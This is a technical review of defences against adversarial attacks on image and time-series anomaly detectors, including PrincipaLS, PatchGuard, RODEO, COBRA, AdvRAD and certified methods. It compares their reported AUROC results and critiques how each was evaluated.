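An example with two values per position shows what the first step removes. Let $\mu = (0.5, 0.5)$, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = (0.8, 0.9)$, so $a$ is 0.5. If an attack adds (0.08, −0.06) to $z$, $a$ stays at 0.5 and the first step removes the change. If it adds (0.06, 0.08), $a$ rises to 0.6 and the change passes through. The attacker can still influence the decoder, but only along directions learned from normal images.

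PrincipaLS learns these means and directions together with the network's weights. At each training step it computes the principal components of the current batch, $h(Z^t)$, and moves the stored components $U$ slightly towards them:

$$U^t = (1-\eta)\,U^{t-1} + \eta\,h(Z^t)$$

The rate η starts at 0.1 for the direction in the first step and at 0.001 for the maps. After training, the components stay fixed, so an attacked image can't shift them. Training also includes adversarial training on normal images.

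### Why discarding information helps a detector

A novelty detector needs only enough information to reconstruct one class. When Lo and colleagues trained PrincipaLS on images of the digit 2, it reconstructed other digits as 2s, even after adversarial changes of up to 76/255. The anomalies therefore still had a high reconstruction error.

Lo and colleagues' tests of individual parts support this explanation. On MNIST, the first step alone raised AUROC under PGD from 0.357 to 0.566, and adding the spatial maps raised it to 0.706. Using 64 directions in the first step instead of one lowered it to 0.557, although clean AUROC barely changed. Discarding too much also hurt performance, since a single spatial map gave 0.549 under attack and reduced clean AUROC from 0.973 to 0.937. They chose eight maps based on these MNIST results, which may slightly inflate the MNIST figure.

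They compared PrincipaLS with adversarial training and four other defences designed for classifiers. The fourth column gives the best of those four on each dataset. All figures except the last column are AUROC under PGD:

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Best of four others | PrincipaLS | PrincipaLS, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.504 | 0.706 | 0.973 |
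| Fashion-MNIST | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.475 | 0.613 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| MVTec-AD | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.638 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.189 | 0.223 | 0.498 |

PrincipaLS did best on all five datasets and slowed detection by only 13%. It also improved the other six detector designs that Lo and colleagues tried.

On the last three datasets, however, AUROC stayed well below 0.5, so these results don't show that the detector is usable under this attack. They also don't show how the method affects an accurate detector, because the undefended one was already weak on these datasets. The closest evidence is from the bottles in MVTec-AD, where the undefended detector had a clean AUROC of 0.870 and PrincipaLS raised AUROC under attack from 0 to only 0.235.

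Even on MNIST, many errors remain. With the threshold set for a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate under attack was 80.3%, compared with 91.2% for adversarial training. The detectors for 2s and 8s also had AUROCs below 0.5.

Lo and colleagues state that PrincipaLS improves performance on clean data. It did on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but clean AUROC fell from 0.667 to 0.638 on MVTec-AD and from 0.523 to 0.498 on ShanghaiTech.

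### Do defences carry over between the tasks?

Lo and colleagues also put PrincipaLS into an image classifier, a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, just before the layer that computes the class scores. The attack and the adversarial training both used a limit of 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.3% | 51.2% |
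| PrincipaLS, 1 direction | 36.0% | 30.6% |
| PrincipaLS, 8 directions | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| PrincipaLS, 64 directions | 72.7% | 48.3% |

They conclude that the two tasks need different defences. The poor result with one direction is almost inevitable given the design. ResNet-18 normally averages its features over all positions before computing the class scores, so with one direction all ten scores would depend on a single number.

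With eight directions, PrincipaLS's robust accuracy was only 4.2 percentage points below that of adversarial training. It also kept a slightly larger share of its correct answers under attack, 66% compared with 61%. Its main drawback was lower clean accuracy. The experiment used only one network and one dataset, and a version of PrincipaLS tuned for classification might do better.

Adversarial training carries over to detectors better than the conclusion suggests. PrincipaLS includes adversarial training, which accounts for about half of its gain over no defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only a tenth on MVTec-AD.

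The difference between the tasks may partly depend on how many classes a model has to represent. Under attack, PrincipaLS had an AUROC of 0.912 when trained with only 0s as normal data, 0.469 with only 2s, and 0.412 with both. The experiments are therefore good evidence that extreme compression suits one-class detectors and harms classifiers, but weaker evidence that defences in general fail to carry over between the tasks.

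### Attempts to break PrincipaLS

Every step of PrincipaLS is differentiable at test time, so ordinary PGD already computes its gradient through the whole defence. Lo and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks that add a second objective to the attack on reconstruction error.

The first attack looks for an image whose code PrincipaLS will leave nearly unchanged:

$$L_A = y\,\lVert \hat X - X\rVert_2 - \lambda_A\,\lVert Z_{\text{after}} - Z_{\text{before}}\rVert_2$$

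Here $Z_{\text{before}}$ and $Z_{\text{after}}$ are the codes before and after PrincipaLS processes them, $y$ is 1 for a normal image and −1 for an anomalous one, and $\lambda_A$ sets the weight of the new goal. The second attack instead moves the processed code away from the processed code of the clean image:

$$L_B = y\,\lVert \hat X - X\rVert_2 + \lambda_B\,\lVert Z_{\text{after}} - Z_{\text{after}}^{\text{clean}}\rVert_2$$

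Both attacks became weaker as the weight on the new goal increased, so ordinary PGD remained the strongest. Lo and colleagues take this as a sign that PrincipaLS is hard to break even for an attacker with full knowledge of it. A simpler explanation is that the extra goals were poorly chosen. The second attack, for example, rewards moving an anomaly's code in any direction, although only some directions would lower its reconstruction error.

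Their standard checks for masked gradients are more reassuring. Attacks with many steps beat one-step attacks, larger perturbation budgets did more damage, and unlimited changes reduced AUROC to zero on every dataset.

There seems to be no published attack by another group aimed specifically at PrincipaLS, but two groups have tested it while presenting rival methods. One test comes from Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Killing it with Zero-Shot*. All the results below are for MVTec-AD with a limit of 2/255:

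| Test | PrincipaLS, clean | PrincipaLS, attacked | APAE, clean | APAE, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lo and colleagues, PGD | 0.638 | 0.243 | 0.621 | 0.058 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues, PGD | 0.638 | 0.243 | 0.621 | 0.047 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues, AutoAttack | 0.638 | 0.126 | 0.621 | 0.018 |
| Cao and colleagues, PGD | 0.464 | 0.160 | 0.647 | 0.299 |

The PGD result for PrincipaLS in the second row is identical to the one in the original paper, so it may have been taken from there rather than measured again. The AutoAttack result is new and about half as high. On four medical datasets, the AUROC of PrincipaLS was also more than 40% lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. This suggests that PrincipaLS is less robust than it appeared under PGD.

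Mirzaei and colleagues don't explain how they adapted AutoAttack to a detector that outputs a single novelty score. One of their other results also looks wrong. AutoAttack should be a stronger test than PGD, but a detector called MSAD had a higher AUROC on MNIST under AutoAttack (0.141) than under PGD (0.032).

Cao and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with APAE ahead of PrincipaLS. They used 256 × 256 images instead of 32 × 32, and their version of PrincipaLS was below chance even without an attack. If they kept the original encoder and eight maps, those maps would have had to represent a grid of 1,024 positions instead of 16, which could explain the poor result. The lead is also uncertain because APAE's search makes the gradient hard to compute. AUROC stayed at about 0.30 when Cao and colleagues used BPDA to get around this, but BPDA's approximate gradient may also have been poor.

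A more demanding attack could target the eight numbers directly. Given an anomalous image, the attacker would find the eight values that make the decoder's output most similar to the image, then alter the image until the encoder produces those values.

### A diffusion model as the detector

Cao and colleagues developed a different way to exploit the loss of information. They first put DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, in front of the detector CFA. On MVTec-AD, with a small amount of noise, clean AUROC was 0.932 but AUROC under attack was only 0.227. With 20 times as many noise steps, AUROC under attack rose to 0.532, but clean AUROC fell to 0.787. The purifier was repairing the defects along with the adversarial changes, which left less for the detector to find.

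Their own method, AdvRAD, uses this side effect. It trains a diffusion model on normal images only, adds noise to the test image, and removes the noise in a single step. It then compares the result with the input. If the model has repaired a scratch, the two images differ there, which raises the novelty score.

On MVTec-AD, AdvRAD averaged an AUROC of 0.939 on clean images and 0.811 under PGD at 2/255, far above the figures for PrincipaLS. But it failed on some categories, with an AUROC under attack of only 0.389 for cables and 0.390 for pills.

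Because AdvRAD uses random noise, EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws, is a more suitable test than ordinary PGD. On VisA, EOT lowered average AUROC from 0.813 to 0.739, and AUROC for candles from 0.633 to 0.462. AdvRAD therefore seems to resist small changes much better than PrincipaLS does, but its inventors ran these tests themselves, and the results don't show how well it would perform at the 8/255 limit common in other work.

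## Defending a novelty detector with synthetic anomalies, pretrained features or certificates

Developers can replace the anomalies missing from a one-class training set with artificial ones, made by damaging normal images or turning them into something else. Adversarial training then has both kinds of input to attack. If $x$ is a normal image and $\tilde x$ a synthetic anomaly, the training problem becomes

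$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, 0) + \max_{\lVert\delta'\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, \tilde x+\delta', 1)\right]$$

where 0 stands for normal and 1 for anomalous. The first attack makes the normal image look anomalous, the second makes the anomaly look normal, and training has to keep the two apart anyway.

Training with synthetic anomalies can make a detector much more robust. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, trained their detector COBRA with and without them. On MVTec-AD, under attacks with a perturbation budget of 2/255, AUROC was 0.751 with synthetic anomalies and 0.108 without.

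### How PatchGuard makes its anomalies

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, damage one small region of each normal image, so they know exactly which pixels are abnormal. The damage should fall on the object, since a mark on the background isn't a defect. Their method works as follows:

1. It makes three mildly altered copies of the image, for example with shifted colours or a little noise.
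2. A pretrained classifier processes all four versions. Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which regions most influence a classifier's output, produces a map for each version, and PatchGuard multiplies the four maps together.
3. It picks a random point in the region with high values and places a rectangle there. Each side is 5% to 30% of the image's width or height, and the rectangle can tilt by up to 45 degrees.
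4. It distorts the pixels inside the rectangle with strong changes such as large rotations, stretching or heavy noise.

The multiplication in step 2 removes regions that matter in only some versions. A part of the object with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 has a product of 0.58, while a patch of background with values of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has a product of 0.004. Nafez and colleagues concede that the classifier is not guaranteed to pick out the object.

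### How PatchGuard's transformer learns

PatchGuard cuts a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches and scores each patch's novelty with a small vision transformer trained from random initial weights. During training, a patch counts as anomalous if more than 5% of its pixels lie inside the rectangle, so the location map supplies 256 labels per image instead of one. The image's novelty score is the mean of its five highest patch scores.

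The training loss adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sum A_{ijk}\,\mathbb{1}(A_{ijk}\le 1/256)}$$

$A_{ijk}$ is the share of attention that patch $j$ gives to patch $k$ in part $i$ of the attention layer. The sum counts only shares below a cut-off, so training lowers $R$ by spreading attention more evenly. With four patches, the cut-off would be 1/4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $R = 1/0.3$, or about 3.3, and shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give $R = 1/0.6$, or about 1.7.

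The idea is that an attacker has a harder time when each patch draws on many others. Nafez and colleagues support it with a mathematical argument, but their inequality is an upper limit on the size of the change an attacker needs. It shows that a change of that size is enough, not that a smaller one would fail. Their experiments are better evidence. All the versions below faced 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 on MVTec-AD:

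| Version of PatchGuard | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| Without the attention term | 0.893 | 0.607 |
| With sparse attention and the attention term | 0.856 | 0.630 |
| With sparse attention, without the attention term | 0.867 | 0.517 |
| With anomalies from CutPaste | 0.791 | 0.603 |
| With anomalies from GLASS | 0.832 | 0.620 |
| With a ResNet-50 instead of the transformer | 0.881 | 0.276 |
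| Without adversarial training | 0.947 | 0.129 |

CutPaste makes anomalies by copying a piece of an image and pasting it elsewhere, and GLASS is another detector that makes its own anomalies. Swapping in anomalies from either one lowers the score by about 0.1. GLASS itself scored only 0.267 after adversarial training, so similar synthetic anomalies can give very different results depending on the detector trained on them.

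The ResNet-50 row exaggerates the advantage of transformers. That version scored each patch without using the rest of the image, and its settings were chosen for the transformer. COBRA uses a smaller convolutional network and still resists attacks well, although with a smaller attack budget.

### An attack that can make a defect easier to find

Across eight industrial and medical datasets, PatchGuard averaged an AUROC of 0.893 on clean images and 0.741 under PGD at 8/255. On MVTec-AD, the strongest of several attacks lowered its AUROC to 0.692. Khan and Krawczyk ran PatchGuard with 20-step PGD and got 0.683, so another group has roughly reproduced the result.

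But these attacks were weaker than they could have been. A worst-case attack can't raise AUROC, yet PatchGuard's AUROC for capsules rose from 0.718 on clean images to 0.796 under PGD, and its AUROC for screws also rose slightly.

The attack's objective may explain the rise. It raises the scores of defect-free patches even in a defective image, as does the objective of Khan and Krawczyk's attack on their own detector, and this can make a defective capsule look more anomalous.

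Nafez and colleagues discuss an attack that leaves normal patches unchanged and say PatchGuard withstands it, but their results tables don't include the attack.

### RODEO: turning a screw into a nail

*RODEO* describes a method that creates whole new images and needs a text label for the normal class. The method looks up words with similar meanings, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a normal image and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. At each step, the vision-language model CLIP steers the result towards one of the new descriptions.

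RODEO picks the starting noise level at random, between 30% and 60% of the full process. Higher levels allow larger changes to the original picture, so the anomalies vary in how far they are from normal. RODEO discards any result that still matches the original label too well. It then trains a classifier on normal images and the remaining anomalies, attacking both during training, and uses the classifier's output for the anomalous class as the novelty score.

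### COBRA: distorting an image until it no longer looks normal

COBRA needs neither text nor a pretrained model. It applies at least two strong distortions to a normal image, such as shuffling its pieces, erasing parts or blurring it heavily. A mild combination might leave the object looking normal, so COBRA checks the result.

For this check, a network first learns to recognise which distortion an image has undergone. COBRA fits a probability model to that network's features for normal images. COBRA accepts a distorted image as an anomaly only if its likelihood under this model falls in the range of the lowest 5% of normal images. Otherwise it tries again with new distortions.

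Its training builds on contrastive learning, which pulls two versions of the same image together in the network's feature space and pushes different images apart. This also pushes normal images away from one another, which doesn't help to separate them from anomalies. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore add a stronger push between each normal image and its own distorted copy. In simplified form, the loss is

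$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+/t}-e^{s_-/t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/t}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity between two versions of the same image, $s_-$ is the similarity between the image and its anomalous copy, and $t$ is a constant. The sum also covers the other images in the batch. As printed, the loss is undefined if $s_-$ exceeds $s_+$, which attacks during training are designed to cause, so the software must handle that case somehow.

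At test time, the method gives a high novelty score to images that aren't similar to any normal training image. On MVTec-AD, the full method's AUROC under attack was 0.751, compared with 0.587 for ordinary contrastive learning and 0.404 for plain classification of normal images and anomalies.

### When real anomalies differ from the synthetic ones

*RODEO* includes a simple model of this problem. Normal inputs cluster around zero, real anomalies around a point $a$, and synthetic ones around a different point $a'$. All three have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best detector trained on the synthetic anomalies places its boundary halfway between zero and $a'$. If the attacker can move an input by a distance ε, the two error rates are

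$$\text{false alarms} = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\varepsilon\right), \qquad \text{misses} = 1-\Phi\left(\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta-\frac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\varepsilon\right)$$

where θ is the angle between the directions of $a$ and $a'$, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With real anomalies at a distance of 4 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Distance of synthetic anomalies | Angle | False alarms | Misses |
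| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0° | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0° | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 0° | 0.02% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 60° | 6.7% | 69.1% |

Synthetic anomalies that are too far from normal data or in the wrong direction make the detector miss real ones. A second theorem shows that if synthetic anomalies lie in every direction, at the same distance from normal data as the real ones, the boundary becomes a sphere at half that distance, which catches real anomalies in any direction. However, the developer would have to know roughly how far away the real ones are.

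Experiments with different sources of anomalies agree with the model. The *RODEO* tests used budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 2/255 for the other two datasets. AUROC under PGD was:

| Source of anomalies | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head-CT | MVTec-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.152 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.693 | 0.428 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| RODEO | 0.702 | 0.946 | 0.686 | 0.149 |

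On CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are other everyday objects and animals, ImageNet photographs work almost as well as RODEO's images, but they are useless for finding a haemorrhage in a brain scan. RODEO does much better on brain scans but still fails on MVTec-AD, where many defects are small scratches and dents.

RODEO's results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST may also overstate how well it works in practice. The words closest to the name of a normal class could well include the names of other classes in the same dataset, such as "truck" for "car". The detector would then train on images much like the test anomalies, an advantage that a factory facing an unknown defect wouldn't have.

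Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA with other sources of anomalies, and the best source changed with the kind of anomaly in the test. AUROC under attack at 2/255 was:

| Source of anomalies | MVTec-AD (defects) | ImageNet (other objects) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting and pasting | 0.708 | 0.434 |
| Rotation | 0.129 | 0.582 |
| Dream-OOD (a text-to-image model) | 0.364 | 0.641 |
| COBRA's filtered distortions | 0.751 | 0.570 |

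None of these tests isolates the defects that least resemble the synthetic anomalies. PatchGuard, for instance, learns from distorted regions, which look different from a missing component. Reporting AUROC under attack separately for each kind of defect would show whether PatchGuard is also robust on defects such as missing components.

### Using features from a pretrained network

A detector can also take its features from a network pretrained on a large collection of images and score a new image by its distance from the nearest normal examples. ZARND, which Mirzaei and colleagues presented in *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, does this with robust features from networks pretrained on ImageNet. It is "zero-shot" in that the network needs no further training on the normal class.

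In the COBRA tests, ZARND's AUROC under attack was 0.560 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, not far below COBRA's 0.623. On skin images at 2/255, it was only 0.146, compared with 0.561 for COBRA. Features learned from photographs may be robust only on images that resemble photographs.

Those tests attacked the final novelty score end to end, so the gradient had to pass through the feature extractor and the nearest-neighbour step. As in Khan and Krawczyk's detector, the nearest-neighbour step may make that gradient too noisy for PGD. COBRA's own score has the same weakness, and its AUROC rose under attack from 0.607 to 0.849 for carpets and from 0.928 to 0.964 on MNIST.

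Khan and Krawczyk's own attack passes through the feature extractor, DINOv2, but uses a small network's predicted distances in place of the nearest-neighbour step. Their defence leaves DINOv2 unchanged and has two parts:

- **PatchShift** scores eight versions of the image, seven of them shifted by random amounts of up to 7 pixels in each direction. DINOv2 cuts images into patches 14 pixels wide, so a shift moves the adversarial change relative to the patch edges. The defence takes the median distance at each position.
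- **FeaturePurifier** is a small network $h$ that corrects the features. It learns from reference images that the researchers have attacked or covered with noise.

If $p$ is a clean patch's features and $\tilde p$ the features after an attack or added noise, the purifier minimises

$$\lVert h(\tilde p)-p\rVert^2+\lVert h(p)-p\rVert^2$$

The first term repairs altered features, and the second keeps clean ones as they are. With four reference images per object and a budget of 8/255, AUROC was:

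| Dataset | Defended, clean | No defence, attacked | Defended, attack ignores the defence | Defended, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MVTec-AD | 0.977 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.895 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.763 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

The adaptive attack averages its gradient over random shifts and passes through the purifier, but still relies on the network that predicts distances. Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the result rules out gradient masking. The VisA row gives reason to doubt this, because the adaptive attack did slightly less damage there than the one that ignores the defence. A stronger adaptive attack probably exists.

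More reference images help. On MVTec-AD, AUROC under the attack that ignores the defence rose from 0.651 with one image to 0.826 with eight.

### Diffusion models for inspection

RODEO uses a diffusion model to turn normal images into anomalies, while AdvRAD, the detector by Cao and colleagues, uses one to repair defects. AdvRAD needs no synthetic anomalies, but its AUROC under PGD at 2/255 on MVTec-AD is 0.811, about the same as the 0.803 of a PatchGuard trained for that attack budget and higher than COBRA's 0.751.

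AdvRAD loses its lead on VisA, where it scored 0.739 under EOT, compared with 0.778 for PatchGuard and 0.738 for COBRA under PGD. At this small budget, a developer could reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as running time or results on the product in question.

### Guaranteeing that a score can't move far

One way to get a certificate for a detector is to build a network whose output can't change faster than its input:

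$$\lvert s(x')-s(x)\rvert \le \lVert x'-x\rVert_2$$

Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz. A network is a chain of layers, so it has this property if no layer increases the distance between two inputs. One way to ensure this is to divide each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Without such a limit, ten layers that each double distances could multiply a small change by 1,024.

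*RODEO*'s comparison includes OCSDF, a detector by Béthune and colleagues that applies 1-Lipschitz networks to one-class detection. OCSDF aims to learn the signed distance from a point to the boundary of the normal data, which is negative for points inside the boundary and positive for points outside.

The certificate follows from the inequality. If the operator's threshold is τ, an attacker must move the score by at least the margin $\lvert s(x)-\tau\rvert$ to change the decision on $x$. The score can't move further than the input does, so any change with an L2 length below the margin leaves the decision the same. This holds even if the network has learned the distance badly, although the margins may then be small.

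A margin of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3/255 to every value of a 32 × 32 colour image, but only 0.33/255 at 224 × 224. Covering changes of 8/255 requires a margin of 1.7 at the smaller size and 12.2 at the larger. The same inequality applies to Goodge and colleagues' exact projection, so it has the same problem with large images.

The inequality also guarantees a minimum AUROC. If the attacker can move each input by a distance of up to $r$, a pair stays in the right order whenever the anomalous input scores more than $2r$ above the normal one. In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 6, six of the nine pairs have gaps above 2 and two have gaps of exactly 2. With $r = 1$, those two can at worst become ties, which count as half, so AUROC can't fall below 7/9, or 0.78.

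In the *RODEO* tests, attacks of size 8/255 reduced OCSDF's AUROC from 0.955 to 0.608 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.229 on CIFAR-10. These results are consistent with OCSDF's certificate, which covers only changes smaller than each image's margin. But on CIFAR-10 the AUROC was close to chance (0.5) even without an attack, so a provable limit on how much the score can change doesn't make the score informative.

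### A certificate for time series

Sensor readings raise a different problem, because a short delay can change many values at once without changing what the readings mean. The series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 have the same spike one step apart, but the L2 distance between them is about 1.4. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches and compresses the time axis to find the best match before measuring the distance, which is zero for these two series.

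Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, present what they call the first certificate for DTW distance. They start from randomised smoothing, but take a percentile of the detector's scores over many noisy copies, since a few extreme scores can distort an average. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, a change of L2 length $r$ can't push the median score below the original percentile

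$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $r = \sigma$, this is the 16th percentile. If even that score is above the threshold, the alarm stays on.

To get from L2 length to DTW distance, they use an envelope around the original series. At each step, the envelope runs from the lowest to the highest value within $w$ steps on either side. The total length of the parts of an altered series that lie outside this envelope can't exceed the DTW distance, provided that the warping is also limited to $w$ steps. If $R$ is the L2 length of the largest change that stays inside the envelope, the triangle inequality gives

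$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \le R+\mathrm{DTW}(x,x')$$

A guarantee for L2 changes up to $r$ therefore covers DTW distances up to $r-R$. Liu and colleagues state a different radius, with $M$ as the largest distance at any single step from the series to the edge of its envelope:

$$e=\sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M$$

This seems too large whenever more than one step contributes to $R$. For example, a series that alternates between 0 and 1 for 100 steps, with $w = 1$, has $M = 1$ and $R = 10$. If $r$ is 11.9, the formula certifies a DTW radius of 5.5, but the triangle inequality supports only 1.9. A series that alternates between 1.2 and −0.2 has a DTW distance of about 2.6 from the original and an L2 distance of 12. It is therefore inside the certified DTW radius but outside the L2 guarantee on which the proof depends.

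Neither formula gives a guarantee when $R$ is at least $r$, so the certificate suits slowly changing signals best. Liu and colleagues also report that the F1 score (which combines missed anomalies and false alarms) was up to 18.7% higher than with ordinary smoothing under DTW attacks. They measured these scores by running attacks, so an error in the radius wouldn't affect them.

### Which image results can be compared

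The table gives the lowest average AUROC that the researchers report under any attack they tested. In every row, the attacker altered both normal and anomalous images.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Clean | Attacked | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCSDF | MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.587 | 0.048 | Run by a rival group |
| RODEO | MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.615 | 0.134 | Weak on clean images |
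| ZARND | MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.716 | 0.301 | Nearest-neighbour gradient |
| COBRA | MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.891 | 0.748 | Carpets score higher under PGD |
| PatchGuard | MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.901 | 0.803 | PGD only |
| RODEO | MVTec-AD | 8/255 | 0.615 | 0.049 | Weak on clean images |
| ZARND | MVTec-AD | 8/255 | 0.716 | 0.110 | Nearest-neighbour gradient |
| Khan and Krawczyk | MVTec-AD | 8/255 | 0.977 | 0.671 | Attack uses predicted distances |
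| PatchGuard | MVTec-AD | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.692 | Capsules score higher under PGD |
| ZARND | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.897 | 0.560 | Nearest-neighbour gradient |
| COBRA | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.837 | 0.607 | Nearest-neighbour gradient |
| OCSDF | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.571 | 0.229 | Run by a rival group |
| RODEO | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.874 | 0.693 | Anomalies may resemble the test set |

Figures for different datasets can't be compared, and those for different attack budgets usually can't either, unless one detector does better despite a larger budget. On CIFAR-10, RODEO's 0.693 at 8/255 beats COBRA's 0.607 at 4/255, because a larger budget can only help the attacker. On MVTec-AD, COBRA does much better than RODEO, as one would expect from the kinds of anomalies the two methods make.

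Khan and Krawczyk's detector and PatchGuard differ by 0.02 at 8/255. This gap is too small to rank them, because they were tested with different attacks and neither attack was the strongest possible.

RODEO, ZARND, COBRA and PatchGuard also share several authors, so agreement among their papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups. Khan and Krawczyk say they re-ran both COBRA and PatchGuard, but only their PatchGuard figures look like a new measurement. Their COBRA figures match the original paper's exactly on two datasets, even though they describe a 20-step attack and the original used 1,000 steps.
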